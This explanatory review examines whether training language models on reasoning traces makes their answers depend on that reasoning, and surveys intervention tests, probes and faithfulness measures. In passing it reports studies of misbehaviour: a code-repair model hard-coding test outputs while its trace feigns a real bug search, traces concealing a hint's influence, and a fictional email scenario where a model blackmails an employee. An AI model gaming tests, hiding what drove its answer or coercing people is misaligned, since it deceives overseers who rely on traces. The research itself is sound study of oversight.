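# Does fine-tuning on step-by-step traces make AI models use their reasoning, in text, images and video?

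## What is fine-tuning on step-by-step traces, and what counts as using them?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Given a question, the model can reply at once (direct answering), or it can first write out intermediate steps, such as sums, deductions, false starts and checks. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought (CoT), and one instance of it is a trace. Many models put tags around the trace so that a program can separate it from the answer, but the network processes both the same way. As Korman (2026) points out in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, prompt, chain of thought and answer are all just tokens in one sequence.

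A trace should help a model because it lets the model write down a partial result and read it back. Without one, a transformer, the network design behind most language models, can do only a limited amount of sequential work per token, because it has a fixed number of layers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that this keeps a single step from carrying out procedures whose length must grow with the problem, such as a search. They note that, in an idealised setting, a transformer that writes t tokens can simulate any t-step computation on a Turing machine. This result shows what a model could do with a trace, but not what a particular model does with one on a particular question.

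Developers often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach a model to write reasoning traces. SFT is further training in which the model learns to predict target texts token by token. In trace fine-tuning, each target text is a reasoning trace followed by the answer.

### Where the traces come from

People can write the traces, but human annotation is expensive and can be noisy (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *SCOTT*). More often, a stronger model, called the teacher, writes them, and the model trained on them is called a distilled model. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) used this method in *OpenThoughts* to build a set of 1.2 million examples in mathematics, code and science. They drew several traces per question from the teacher, which produced at least sixteen times as many examples from the same questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full set scored 53% on the 2025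 AIME, a mathematics competition, about 15 points above a distilled model of the same size from the company DeepSeek.

Teachers make mistakes, so many projects keep only traces that end in the known correct answer. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) started from 1,800 economics problems and kept the 868 that its teacher solved. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) describes a similar procedure for questions about charts, in which a program checks that the trace and answer tags are present and compares the answer with the true one. These checks don't establish that the reasoning is sound, since a faulty argument can reach the right answer. It is also unclear whether filtering improves accuracy much. Guha and colleagues tried many verification and filtering methods and found no significant improvement from any of them.

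Some traces are written by a model that already has the correct answer. In *STaR* (2022), a model attempts a set of problems, and its successful traces go into the training data. For each problem it failed, the model receives the correct answer and writes a rationale leading to it, which is also added to the data. The method works less well on yes/no questions, because a guess is right half the time and many poor rationales end up in the training data. In *SCOTT*, the teacher model sees the correct answer to every question before it writes. The same researchers had read 100 rationales by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and found that 42% added no information beyond the question and 37% did not justify the answer. A model trained on rationales written from a known answer sees the trace before the answer, although the model that wrote them had the answer first.

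### The training loss

SFT adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the target text more probable. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard loss. For one example it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}), \qquad y = [r; a],$$

where q is the question, r the trace, a the answer, y the two joined together, and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> the part of the target before token t. Each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. A token at probability 0.5 adds about 0.69, and one at 0.99 adds about 0.01. The sum splits into two parts:

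$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid q) \; - \; \log p_\theta(a \mid q, r).$$

The trace term falls as the model gets better at writing traces like those in the data. The answer term falls as the model gets better at predicting the answer, with both the question and the trace as input.

Yu and colleagues write that optimising this loss over long traces "compels the model to internalize intrinsic causal structures", but "compels" is stronger than the formula supports. Filtering by correctness tends to leave a training set in which every question has a single answer. A model trained on such a set could bring the answer term to its minimum of zero by mapping questions directly to answers, without using the trace.

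Whether a model learns to get its answer from the trace or directly from the question depends on how hard each mapping is to learn. Multiplying two long numbers in one step is difficult, while copying the product from the last line of a trace is easy, so the model should learn to use the trace. If the wording of a yes/no question reveals the answer, the direct mapping is at least as easy. In the *SCOTT* study, Wang and colleagues warn that correlations between question and answer offer their own student models such a shortcut, so a student may treat writing the rationale and predicting the answer as two independent processes.

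Trace length also matters, because standard SFT counts every token equally. Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026), who train models on questions about images in *Balanced Thinking*, cite a dataset whose traces are on average 150 times as long as its answers. The answer then makes up less than 1% of the terms in the loss, so getting it wrong barely changes the total. Tokens within the trace also contribute unequally. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that the tokens with the highest loss after training were mostly those that mark a turn in the argument, while routine calculation such as "3 + 2 = 5" contributed little. Training therefore mostly pushes the model to learn how to write a trace.

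Korman found a related problem with the roles of trace and answer reversed. He trained a small model to reconstruct traces from a question and its answer. Under the ordinary likelihood loss, the model tended to ignore the answer it was given, and some of its traces led to wrong answers. Korman thinks the likely cause was again the imbalance in length, and he added a loss term that pushed the model to take the answer into account.

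Giving the answer more weight in the loss would not ensure that the model uses the trace either. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Kou and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training stage that computes the loss only on answer tokens, with the trace still visible as context. The question is also visible, so the model can still learn to predict the answer from the question without using the trace.

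### Two paths to the answer

A simple picture captures the problem. It has three variables, the question, the trace and the answer, and two paths:

- question → trace → answer
- question → answer

A model's answer depends on its written reasoning if changing the reasoning, while keeping the question fixed, changes the answer. A model can use both its written reasoning and the question directly to reach an answer, and it may rely more on one or the other depending on the task.

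Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a version of this picture in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* They start from the instruction, meaning the wording of the prompt and any hint in it, and keep the underlying problem constant. They distinguish four structures. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the answer only through the trace. In a common-cause structure, the instruction affects the trace and the answer separately, so the trace explains an answer that it did not produce. In full connection, the instruction affects the answer both directly and through the trace. In isolation, neither the instruction nor the trace affects the answer, which the model either takes directly from the problem or guesses.

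Their results for GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, differ sharply between tasks. In addition of long numbers, replacing digits in the trace with random ones lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while keeping the trace intact and adding a wrong suggestion to the prompt lowered it to 22.8%. On school-level word problems, corrupting the numbers in the trace lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%. Such intervention tests have difficulties, but these figures make it hard to say that a model simply does or doesn't use its reasoning. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) later extended the scheme to models trained specifically to reason, through either distillation or reinforcement learning.

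Making a model answer from the trace alone is difficult, according to *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), because a question has one correct answer but many valid traces. A model forced from the start to determine the answer by the trace may learn degenerate traces that merely state the answer. Ordinary models therefore keep the question in view, which helps them interpret the trace but also lets them answer without using it. *CASE* also notes that a model does worse if it ignores the trace once the training data pairs one question with different traces that lead to different answers, an idea behind several changed training objectives. Filtering out traces with wrong answers can remove this incentive. If two traces for one question end in 84 and 86 and both stay in the data, only the trace indicates which number comes next. If the wrong one is discarded, the model no longer needs the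 trace to tell which answer follows.

Answer-only fine-tuning removes the trace from the target and computes the loss only on the answer, which trains the direct path from question to answer. It is the natural baseline for trace fine-tuning because both methods give the model practice on the task. Without it, gains are hard to interpret. For example, Perek and colleagues used trace fine-tuning to raise one model's accuracy on IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams, from 37.4% to 67.5%. Their training data included 15,241 IconQA examples and they had no answer-only comparison, so the traces may account for much or little of that gain.

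In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several traces and answers for a question, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. Perek and colleagues, for instance, give a quarter of a point for each of four correctly placed tags and a further reward when the answer exactly matches the reference. They don't score the reasoning between the tags. This scheme reinforces a trace that leads the model to a correct answer it would otherwise have missed, but it also reinforces a trace the model didn't use if the model would have got the answer right anyway.

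### Four properties that come apart

Published claims that a model "reasons" can refer to any of four properties:

- **Accuracy gain:** the model answers more questions correctly with reasoning than without it. The comparison may be between writing a trace and answering directly, or between training on traces and training on answers alone.
- **Dependence:** the answer changes when the trace changes and the question does not.
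- **Disclosure:** the trace names the factors that in fact moved the answer.
- **Trace validity:** the steps are correct and lead to the answer.

Suppose a model has to find the price of six tickets at 14 euros each, and a note under the question says that a colleague got 84. The model writes "6 × 10 = 60, 6 × 4 = 26, 60 + 26 = 84" and answers 84. The answer is right, but the trace is invalid because 6 × 4 is 24 and 60 + 26 is 86. An experimenter changes the 60 to 70, and the model still answers 84, so this edit gives no evidence that the answer depends on the trace. The experimenter then deletes the colleague's note, and the answer becomes 74. The note influenced the answer but does not appear in the trace, which is a failure of disclosure. Correcting the arithmetic would make the trace valid without making the answer depend on it. A second model might always answer with the total in its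 trace. Given the faulty 26, it would add correctly and answer 86. Its trace would be invalid and its answer wrong, but the answer would depend completely on the trace. Measuring accuracy gain requires many questions, answered with and without reasoning.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) distinguish three properties within what many papers call faithfulness. A trace is sufficient if it contains enough information to determine the answer, complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the trace is known, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. Necessity corresponds to dependence. A trace can be sufficient without being necessary, as when it ends in the right number but the model took that number from the question. It can also be necessary but incomplete, as when it leaves out a hint that affected the answer.

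### Images and video

A vision-language model is a language model that can also take images or video as input. *Video-LMM Post-Training* (Tang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A vision encoder converts an image, or frames from a video, into numerical representations. A connector, typically one or a few simple network layers, projects these into the space in which the language model represents words. The resulting visual tokens go into the prompt with the question. Long videos yield too many tokens, so systems often select shots or frames. Trace fine-tuning uses the same token-by-token loss as for text.

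In the three-variable picture, the question now includes everything the model sees. The direct path therefore also carries visual information, so the model can use the image while producing its answer, whatever the trace said about it. Traces may also be wrong in a new way, by describing things that the image does not show. Groundedness means being true to the image or video.

The way developers make visual traces adds to that risk. In the dataset that Perek and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, wrote the traces from a multimodal model's output, without access to the images. For video, Tang and colleagues describe a procedure in which a language model drafts the reasoning from scene descriptions, speech transcripts and shot lists, and a vision-language model then revises the draft against actual frames.

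### Why readers of traces need to know

Some people read traces to check a model for shortcuts, deception or errors that the answer alone would hide. Above all, they need the trace to disclose what influenced the answer. Jia and colleagues describe a code-repair model that can pass the visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs while its trace describes a genuine search for the bug. A monitor who trusts that trace will miss the cheating. Jia and colleagues also tested models on science questions with planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, its influence was acknowledged in 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces and 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's.

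Teachers and engineers who use a trace as a worked solution care instead about its validity. Nwadike and colleagues point out that when an agent uses tools, one wrong intermediate step can compromise later actions even if the final answer is right. Anyone who hopes to improve an answer by correcting the reasoning needs the answer to depend on that reasoning. When Bao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 flawless traces, its accuracy rose from 74.2% to 100% on word problems but fell from 78.2% to 76.8% on addition.

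## How can we tell whether an answer depends on the written reasoning?

To find out whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, researchers run intervention tests, in which they keep the question fixed, change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Reading the trace isn't enough, because a model can write the same words whether or not its answer depends on them.

Suppose a train leaves at 14:35 and travels for 2 hours 50 minutes. A model has to pick the arrival time from four options, and it writes:

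1. Adding the hours gives 14 + 2 = 16.
2. Adding the minutes gives 35 + 50 = 85, which is 1 hour 25 minutes.
3. 16:00 plus 1 hour 25 minutes is 17:25.

### Editing the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested four ways of editing a reasoning trace on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, and a lot of later work builds on them. The simplest is to cut the trace short and ask for the answer immediately. If the model already picks 17:25 after line 1, its answer didn't depend on lines 2 and 3.

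In the added-mistake test, another model rewrites one line to include an error, such as 35 + 50 = 75, and the tested model writes the rest of the trace. A model that relies on its trace should then answer 17:15.

Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording matters. A model that can't see the question rewords the opening of the trace, and the tested model continues from there. If accuracy falls, the original phrasing might have carried information that a human reader would miss. The last edit replaces the whole trace with rows of dots. Extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers, and this edit tests whether that computation alone explains the gain in accuracy.

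Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 traces per question on eight multiple-choice tasks, with traces averaging about four sentences. Replacing the traces with filler text produced no gain in accuracy, and paraphrased traces did about as well as the originals on almost every task. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the content of the traces.

The results of the other two edits, truncation and adding mistakes, varied widely from task to task. For truncation, the researchers plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the trace they had kept. The score is the area above this curve, so zero means that cutting the trace never changed the answer. They scored added mistakes in a similar way.

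| Task | Truncation score | Added-mistake score | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% | +15.32 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% | +1.02 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% | +3.77 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% | −4.69 |
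| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% | +4.38 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% | +2.71 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% | +2.28 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% | +0.77 |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks with the lowest rates.

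To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that needs less computation: how often the answer after a full trace differs from the answer given without one. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, whose difficulty they could control, larger models again changed their answers less often, and every model changed fewer answers on easier sums. A likely reason is that a more capable model can already solve the problem without writing anything down. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from traces on the multiple-choice tasks. These figures describe chat models from 2023, and current reasoning models can write hundreds of steps, so the tests remain more useful than the figures.

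### Equal gains, different flip rates

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes when the experimenter changes or removes the trace. It can differ widely between models that gain equally from reasoning.

Two models could each get 60 of 100 questions right when answering directly and 70 right with a trace. The first might change 10 answers, all from wrong to right. The second might change 50: it corrects 28 wrong answers, changes 18 right answers to wrong ones and swaps 4 wrong answers for other wrong answers. Both gain 10 points, but their flip rates are 10% and 50%. A 10-point gain means that at least 10% of answers flipped, but the flip rate could be much higher.

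In the table, for example, LogiQA and ARC Easy gained almost the same from traces, about one point each, yet their truncation scores were 0.26 and 0.02. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared models in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. Distilled models changed 65% of their initial answers and instruction-tuned models only 25%, although their final accuracy was often similar.

### Following the answer's probability

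Counting flips can miss a step's effect, since a step can make an answer much more or less likely without changing which option is most likely. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore tracked the probability of the option that the model eventually chose. After each step of the trace, they added an instruction to answer based on the reasoning so far and recorded that probability.

For the train question, suppose the probability of 17:25 is 0.30 before any reasoning, 0.35 after line 1, 0.90 after line 2 and 0.98 after line 3. Most of the rise comes with line 2. If the probability had been 0.95 throughout, the trace would have had little visible effect.

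The experimenter can also replace a step and measure the fall. Suppose they put the faulty "35 + 50 = 75" in line 2, leave out line 3 and ask for the answer. The probability of 17:25 drops from 0.9 to 0.3. Researchers often express such a change as a difference in natural logarithms, in units called nats:

$$\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.3 = \ln \frac{0.9}{0.3} = \ln 3 \approx 1.1 \text{ nats}.$$

If 17:15 now has a probability of 0.6, the model's preferred answer has flipped. If the remaining 0.7 is instead split among the other options as 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, 17:25 is still the favourite at 0.3, and a flip test detects no change. In both cases, the log-probability of 17:25 has fallen by 1.1 nats. This measure depends on the ratio of the probabilities before and after, so a fall from 0.09 to 0.03 is also 1.1 nats, though it affects the model's answer far less. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 is only 0.12 nats.

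In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each reasoning step without interrupting the model to force an answer. They generated 50 continuations from the end of each step and calculated the share that reached the original final answer. A step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the change in that share since the end of the previous step. In one geometry problem, the share rose from about 52% to 94% after a step in which the model questioned the coordinates of a point and so uncovered a sign error.

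A forced answer shows what the model can answer now, while continuations show where its reasoning is likely to lead. After line 1 of the train example, a model might not yet be able to name the arrival time, but might be almost certain to work it out if it kept reasoning. It would then give 17:25 a low probability when forced to answer, even though nearly all continuations would end in 17:25.

### Reading the answer from internal states

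A language model's layers represent each token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the model's final answer from these activations. If the probe succeeds early in the trace, the activations contained information about the answer before the model wrote it.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes, forced answers and a monitor on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The monitor was a second language model that read the text so far and reported whether it pointed to an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, most closely for DeepSeek-R1.

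Finding a model's answer early with a probe doesn't prove that the later text had no effect, because different text might still have changed the answer. The probe may also be detecting only the next word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model wrote the name of a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to find the final answer at the same positions, succeeded 22.1% of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6%. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it, with accuracy rising from chance sixteen tokens before to 85.7% one token before.

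This pattern didn't hold when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU. There, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task and type of probe had all changed, so they couldn't tell which change caused the difference.

The probe's position in the trace also matters, because a probe at the end may pick up information copied from the trace itself, according to *Why2Speak* (2026). In its experiments, a probe on the model's activations predicted the model's decision no better than the text alone did through the first three-quarters of the reasoning. The probe scored 0.64 to 0.68 in that part of the trace and 0.976 at the end (0.5 is chance).

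A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested this by deleting parts of the model's internal state. They split activations into features and identified those active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a trace. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the answer's probability fell. A large overlap between the two runs made a large fall only 8% more likely than usual, so similar internal states are weak evidence of a shared cause. The experiment didn't change the trace itself, so even a large fall doesn't show that the answer depends on what the model wrote.

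### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues define sufficiency, completeness and necessity formally. Write P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer.

For a trace to be sufficient, it must leave little uncertainty about the answer, as measured by the entropy H(A | C). Jia and colleagues estimate this entropy with a separate model that sees the trace but not the prompt. With four answer options, the entropy is about 0.17 nats if that model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and 1.39 nats if it gives all four the same probability.

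For a trace to be complete, the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) must be close to zero. It measures how much information the prompt (P) adds about the answer (A) once the trace (C) is known.

Necessity, which corresponds to dependence, has no such formula, because it concerns cause and effect. Transcripts alone can't establish it.

Jia and colleagues estimate completeness by hiding the prompt from the network as it produces the answer, and necessity by hiding the trace. In each case, they measure how much the answer probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average difference in log-probability. Their alternative method uses gradients to calculate how strongly a tiny change to each token's representation would affect the answer, then compares the total for the trace with the total for the prompt.

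They checked these measures on their hinted science questions, where Qwen3-8B had acknowledged the hints more often than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B scored better on the gradient measures, as they had expected. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B scored better on the KL measure of necessity, which they took as a failure of that measure. But a model can acknowledge a hint and still take its answer straight from it, without depending on the written reasoning, so the KL result may be correct about necessity. The KL measure of completeness has a clearer problem, since it became erratic when a model was almost certain of its answers. The gradient measures were steadier, but they describe the effect of very small changes and may not predict the effect of replacing a whole step.

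### Hints test disclosure

The cue test changes the question instead of the trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues add to the prompt either a claim that a Stanford professor favours a randomly chosen option, or hidden-looking metadata that lists that option as the answer. They run each question with and without the cue and keep the cases where the model switches to the suggested option. Another model then reads the traces and passes only those in which the first model acknowledges that the cue helped determine its answer. Merely mentioning the professor isn't enough.

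This test measures disclosure, or whether the trace mentions the influence of a cue that the experimenter knows changed the answer. It can't show whether the answer depended on the trace, because the cue may have acted directly on the answer or changed the reasoning that led to it. The same ambiguity arises if an experimenter replaces the video that accompanies a question and the answer changes.

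In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. They selected 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's hint made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the first sentence of the trace under the same question with the hint removed, let the model finish 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more of the trace they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The traces therefore influenced the answer even though they didn't disclose the hint, which had biased many small choices in the reasoning.

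The reverse also happens. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found cases in which the reasoning model QwQ-32B acknowledged the cue, but the probability of its answer was already high before the trace began and barely changed as the trace went on.

A cue can reduce the dependence that researchers want to study. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 moral dilemmas and found that 58% of its traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer when there was no cue, compared with only 15% when there was one.

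### Objections and replies

Lanham and colleagues could not check whether their tests were accurate, because they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers. Later researchers have found several ways the tests can give misleading results.

Comparing a model's answers with and without a trace may partly measure its ability. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this comparison on three families of open models and reproduced some of the trends with model size. They noticed that weak models often kept the same answer only because they favoured a particular letter. To correct for this, they divided the share of unchanged answers by the share of questions on which a model picks the same letter after the options are reshuffled. The corrected score tracked accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.74, compared with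 0.025 before the correction. They therefore doubted that the score measures faithfulness.

Part of this correlation may come from the correction itself. A model that always answers A keeps its letter every time, so it scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1. A strong model that follows the content keeps its letter on only about a quarter of four-option questions. If 90% of its answers stay the same with a trace, it scores 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6. A real link would also be unsurprising, because a model that can answer correctly without a trace is unlikely to change its answer when given one. Comparisons of how much two models depend on their reasoning therefore need to control for accuracy, but the correlation doesn't show that the dependence is unreal.

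Another objection is that edited traces are unnatural, and a model may ignore a sentence it would never have written. Macar and colleagues tested this in a fictional scenario in which a model handling a company's email can blackmail an employee. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the model's traces. Some were handwritten and some came from other traces. For the rest, they sampled the model at that point until it produced a sentence with the right meaning. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next lines 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. Only the model's own sentences produced large changes in how often it chose blackmail.

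In mathematics, by contrast, models ignored handwritten sentences only 9.2% of the time and their own sentences 32.3% of the time, perhaps because a correction to a calculation makes sense in any context. This objection therefore applies less to an arithmetic test with inserted mistakes than to a test on open-ended decisions, where an edit that has no effect is weak evidence that the trace doesn't matter.

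Edits can also exaggerate dependence, because they add or remove information. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, inserted one sentence that gave away the answer at different places in otherwise unchanged traces. Depending on where the sentence was, the truncation score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and the added-mistake score from 0.36 to 0.54. They prefer to shuffle the steps, which keeps the content of each one, and measure the fall in the answer's log-probability. This score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12. But shuffling can miss dependence when the order of the steps doesn't matter. A model could use both lines 1 and 2 of the train example and show no effect when they are swapped. Yu and colleagues also compute the score with a frozen copy of the model from before training, which may not respond to the steps as the trained model does. They mainly wanted to use the score as a training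 reward. Models that they rewarded instead for sensitivity to truncation learned to write short, uninformative traces.

Models can also undo the edit. After the faulty "35 + 50 = 75", a model may write "wait, that should be 85" and still answer 17:25. The added-mistake test counts this as an unchanged answer, although the model may have relied heavily on the corrected line. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that corrupts one step and cuts off everything after it. This prevents the repair, but it also removes any later steps that the model would have used. Macar and colleagues keep the later text and resample whenever the deleted idea returns, until it no longer appears. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences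 that formed a plan were harder to remove and had more effect.

Even without a repair, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the trace is a post-hoc rationale. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that a model may seriously consider other options before returning to its first choice. Its probabilities would then shift during the trace even though its first and final answers are the same. Redundancy can also hide dependence on the trace. If two lines contain the same result, deleting only one may leave the answer unchanged, while deleting both changes it.

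Du and colleagues give a related example about their own measure, advantage. A strong model evaluating a logical expression may reach the right answer from any point in its trace. A step that works out part of the expression then has an advantage of zero, because the model would have worked it out anyway. But if the model had written something substantively different there, it might have gone wrong. Zero advantage means that the step was predictable, but the answer may still depend on it.

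How important a step looks is a poor guide to whether it affects the answer, although asking a person or another model to judge would be much easier than measuring the effect. In the geometry problem from Du and colleagues, an earlier step read much like the decisive one, questioning the setup and proposing to check it, but had no effect on the likely answer. They also asked language models to pick out the steps that mattered in traces by Qwen3-1.7B, where only 1.8% of steps did. The best of these judges achieved about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on traces with wrong answers, but only 10–20% on traces with correct ones.

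Tests that edit traces also agree poorly with labels of whether individual traces are faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports this agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For logic questions, the added-mistake test scored between 6.1 and 29.6 across four models, and the step-removal test scored between −7.6 and 15.2. The tests and labels may disagree partly because "faithful" covers several properties. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that existing metrics measure different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers shouldn't treat them as interchangeable.

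A prompt that asks for reasoning can distort tests that need an immediate answer. In *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models* (Li, Qiu and Xu, 2026), the researchers ended the prompt with "Let me think step by step" but read the probabilities of the answer letters before the model had written anything. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with and without images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 80.76% to 45.48%. When they shuffled the options, the model chose the first one 93.54% of the time, whatever it contained.

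The same internal state still contained the answer. A probe recovered it with 78.94% accuracy, and the model reached 75.24% when it wrote its reasoning first. The instruction had prepared the model to begin an explanation, so its ranking of the answer letters at that point was misleading. The effect on accuracy varied, with a drop of 54 points on a set of questions about diagrams and a gain of almost 6 on another benchmark.

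This could distort a graph of the answer's probability over a trace. If the first reading is too low for this reason, the later rise will seem to come from the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues and Lewis-Lim and colleagues reduce the risk by asking for an answer at each point, and Li and colleagues found that endings such as "Answer:" worked well. Researchers can also compare the first reading with the model's accuracy when it answers directly. If the first reading is much lower, the prompt is probably the cause.

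## Do language models trained on traces depend on their reasoning more?

Language models trained on traces depend on their reasoning more on some tasks, but the difference is smaller than the best-known figures suggest. Distilled models change their answers after reasoning far more often than other models do, partly because the answers they give before reasoning are so poor. When researchers corrupt the trace, they find little difference between a distilled model and a chat model built on the same base.

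### Answers before and after reasoning

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared eight open models of three kinds. Three were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained with SFT and human feedback to follow requests: the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Two more, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, were also trained with RL on reasoning tasks. The other three were distilled models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces: R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

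The multiple-choice questions came from five sources: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), StrategyQA (yes/no questions that require combining facts), MuSR (puzzles set in long stories), the LSAT (the American law-school admission test) and GPQA. The researchers chose most of these because earlier work had found that chain of thought helped little on them. For each question, they compared the option a model favoured before any reasoning with the one it chose afterwards.

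The flip rate was 24% for RL-trained models, about the same as the 25% for instruction-tuned models and far below the 65% for distilled ones. Averaged over the nine test sets that make up the five sources, reasoning raised accuracy by about 30 points for distilled models, 14 for RL-trained models and less than 1 for instruction-tuned models. The changes in answers therefore mostly helped RL-trained models, but roughly cancelled out in instruction-tuned ones.

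In instruction-tuned models, the probability of the final answer hardly changed during the trace on most tasks, although it shifted more on GPQA. In distilled models it rose clearly, often in one sharp jump near the end. Qwen3-32B mostly resembled the instruction-tuned models, while QwQ-32B's probabilities shifted more, even when its answer stayed the same.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the late jump as a sign that distilled models need the whole trace. But the last step of a trace often states the answer, and a model that only copied that answer would produce the same jump, so the curve doesn't show how much the earlier steps contributed.

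A strong influence on the answer did not guarantee disclosure either. When distilled models followed the professor's suggestion in the cue test, their traces acknowledged its influence in 33–51% of cases, after correction for random switching. The figure was 40–42% for RL-trained models and at most 11% for instruction-tuned models. When the suggested answer was in metadata, RL-trained models acknowledged it in 33–72% of cases, but the two smaller distilled models did so in at most 7%.

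In those two smaller models, the probability of the suggested answer often rose over the course of the trace, whether or not the trace mentioned the cue. If the cue had influenced the answer only directly, rather than through the trace, the probability should have been high from the start. The traces that left out the cue therefore helped lead the model to the suggested answer without showing where the suggestion came from.

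### Weak direct answers

A flip rate can be high because the trace strongly influences the answer or because the first answer was poor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how uncertain each model was before reasoning, on a scale from 0 (certain of one option) to 1 (all options equally likely). On CommonsenseQA, distilled models averaged 0.59, instruction-tuned models 0.14 and RL-trained models 0.13. Distilled models were the least certain on every source except StrategyQA, where RL-trained models reached 0.72.

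The accuracy figures for two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base show what this uncertainty does to the comparison:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, direct | With trace | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, direct | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 87% | 86% | 19% | 86% |
| StrategyQA | 69% | 78% | 47% | 78% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 58% | 56% | 22% | 89% |
| LSAT, reading comprehension | 87% | 82% | 86% | 86% |
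| LSAT, logical reasoning | 85% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 34% | 36% | 37% | 80% |
| GPQA | 36% | 47% | 38% | 61% |

CommonsenseQA has five options, so the distilled model's 19% is no better than guessing. The model probably knows more than that, since its sibling scores 87% and the model itself answers 86% of the LSAT reading questions directly. The request for an immediate answer probably failed to bring out what the model could have answered, as happened in the vision-language models that Li, Qiu and Xu tested. If the model's first answer is effectively a random pick from five options, its final answer will differ about 80% of the time, even if the model could have given that final answer at once under a better prompt.

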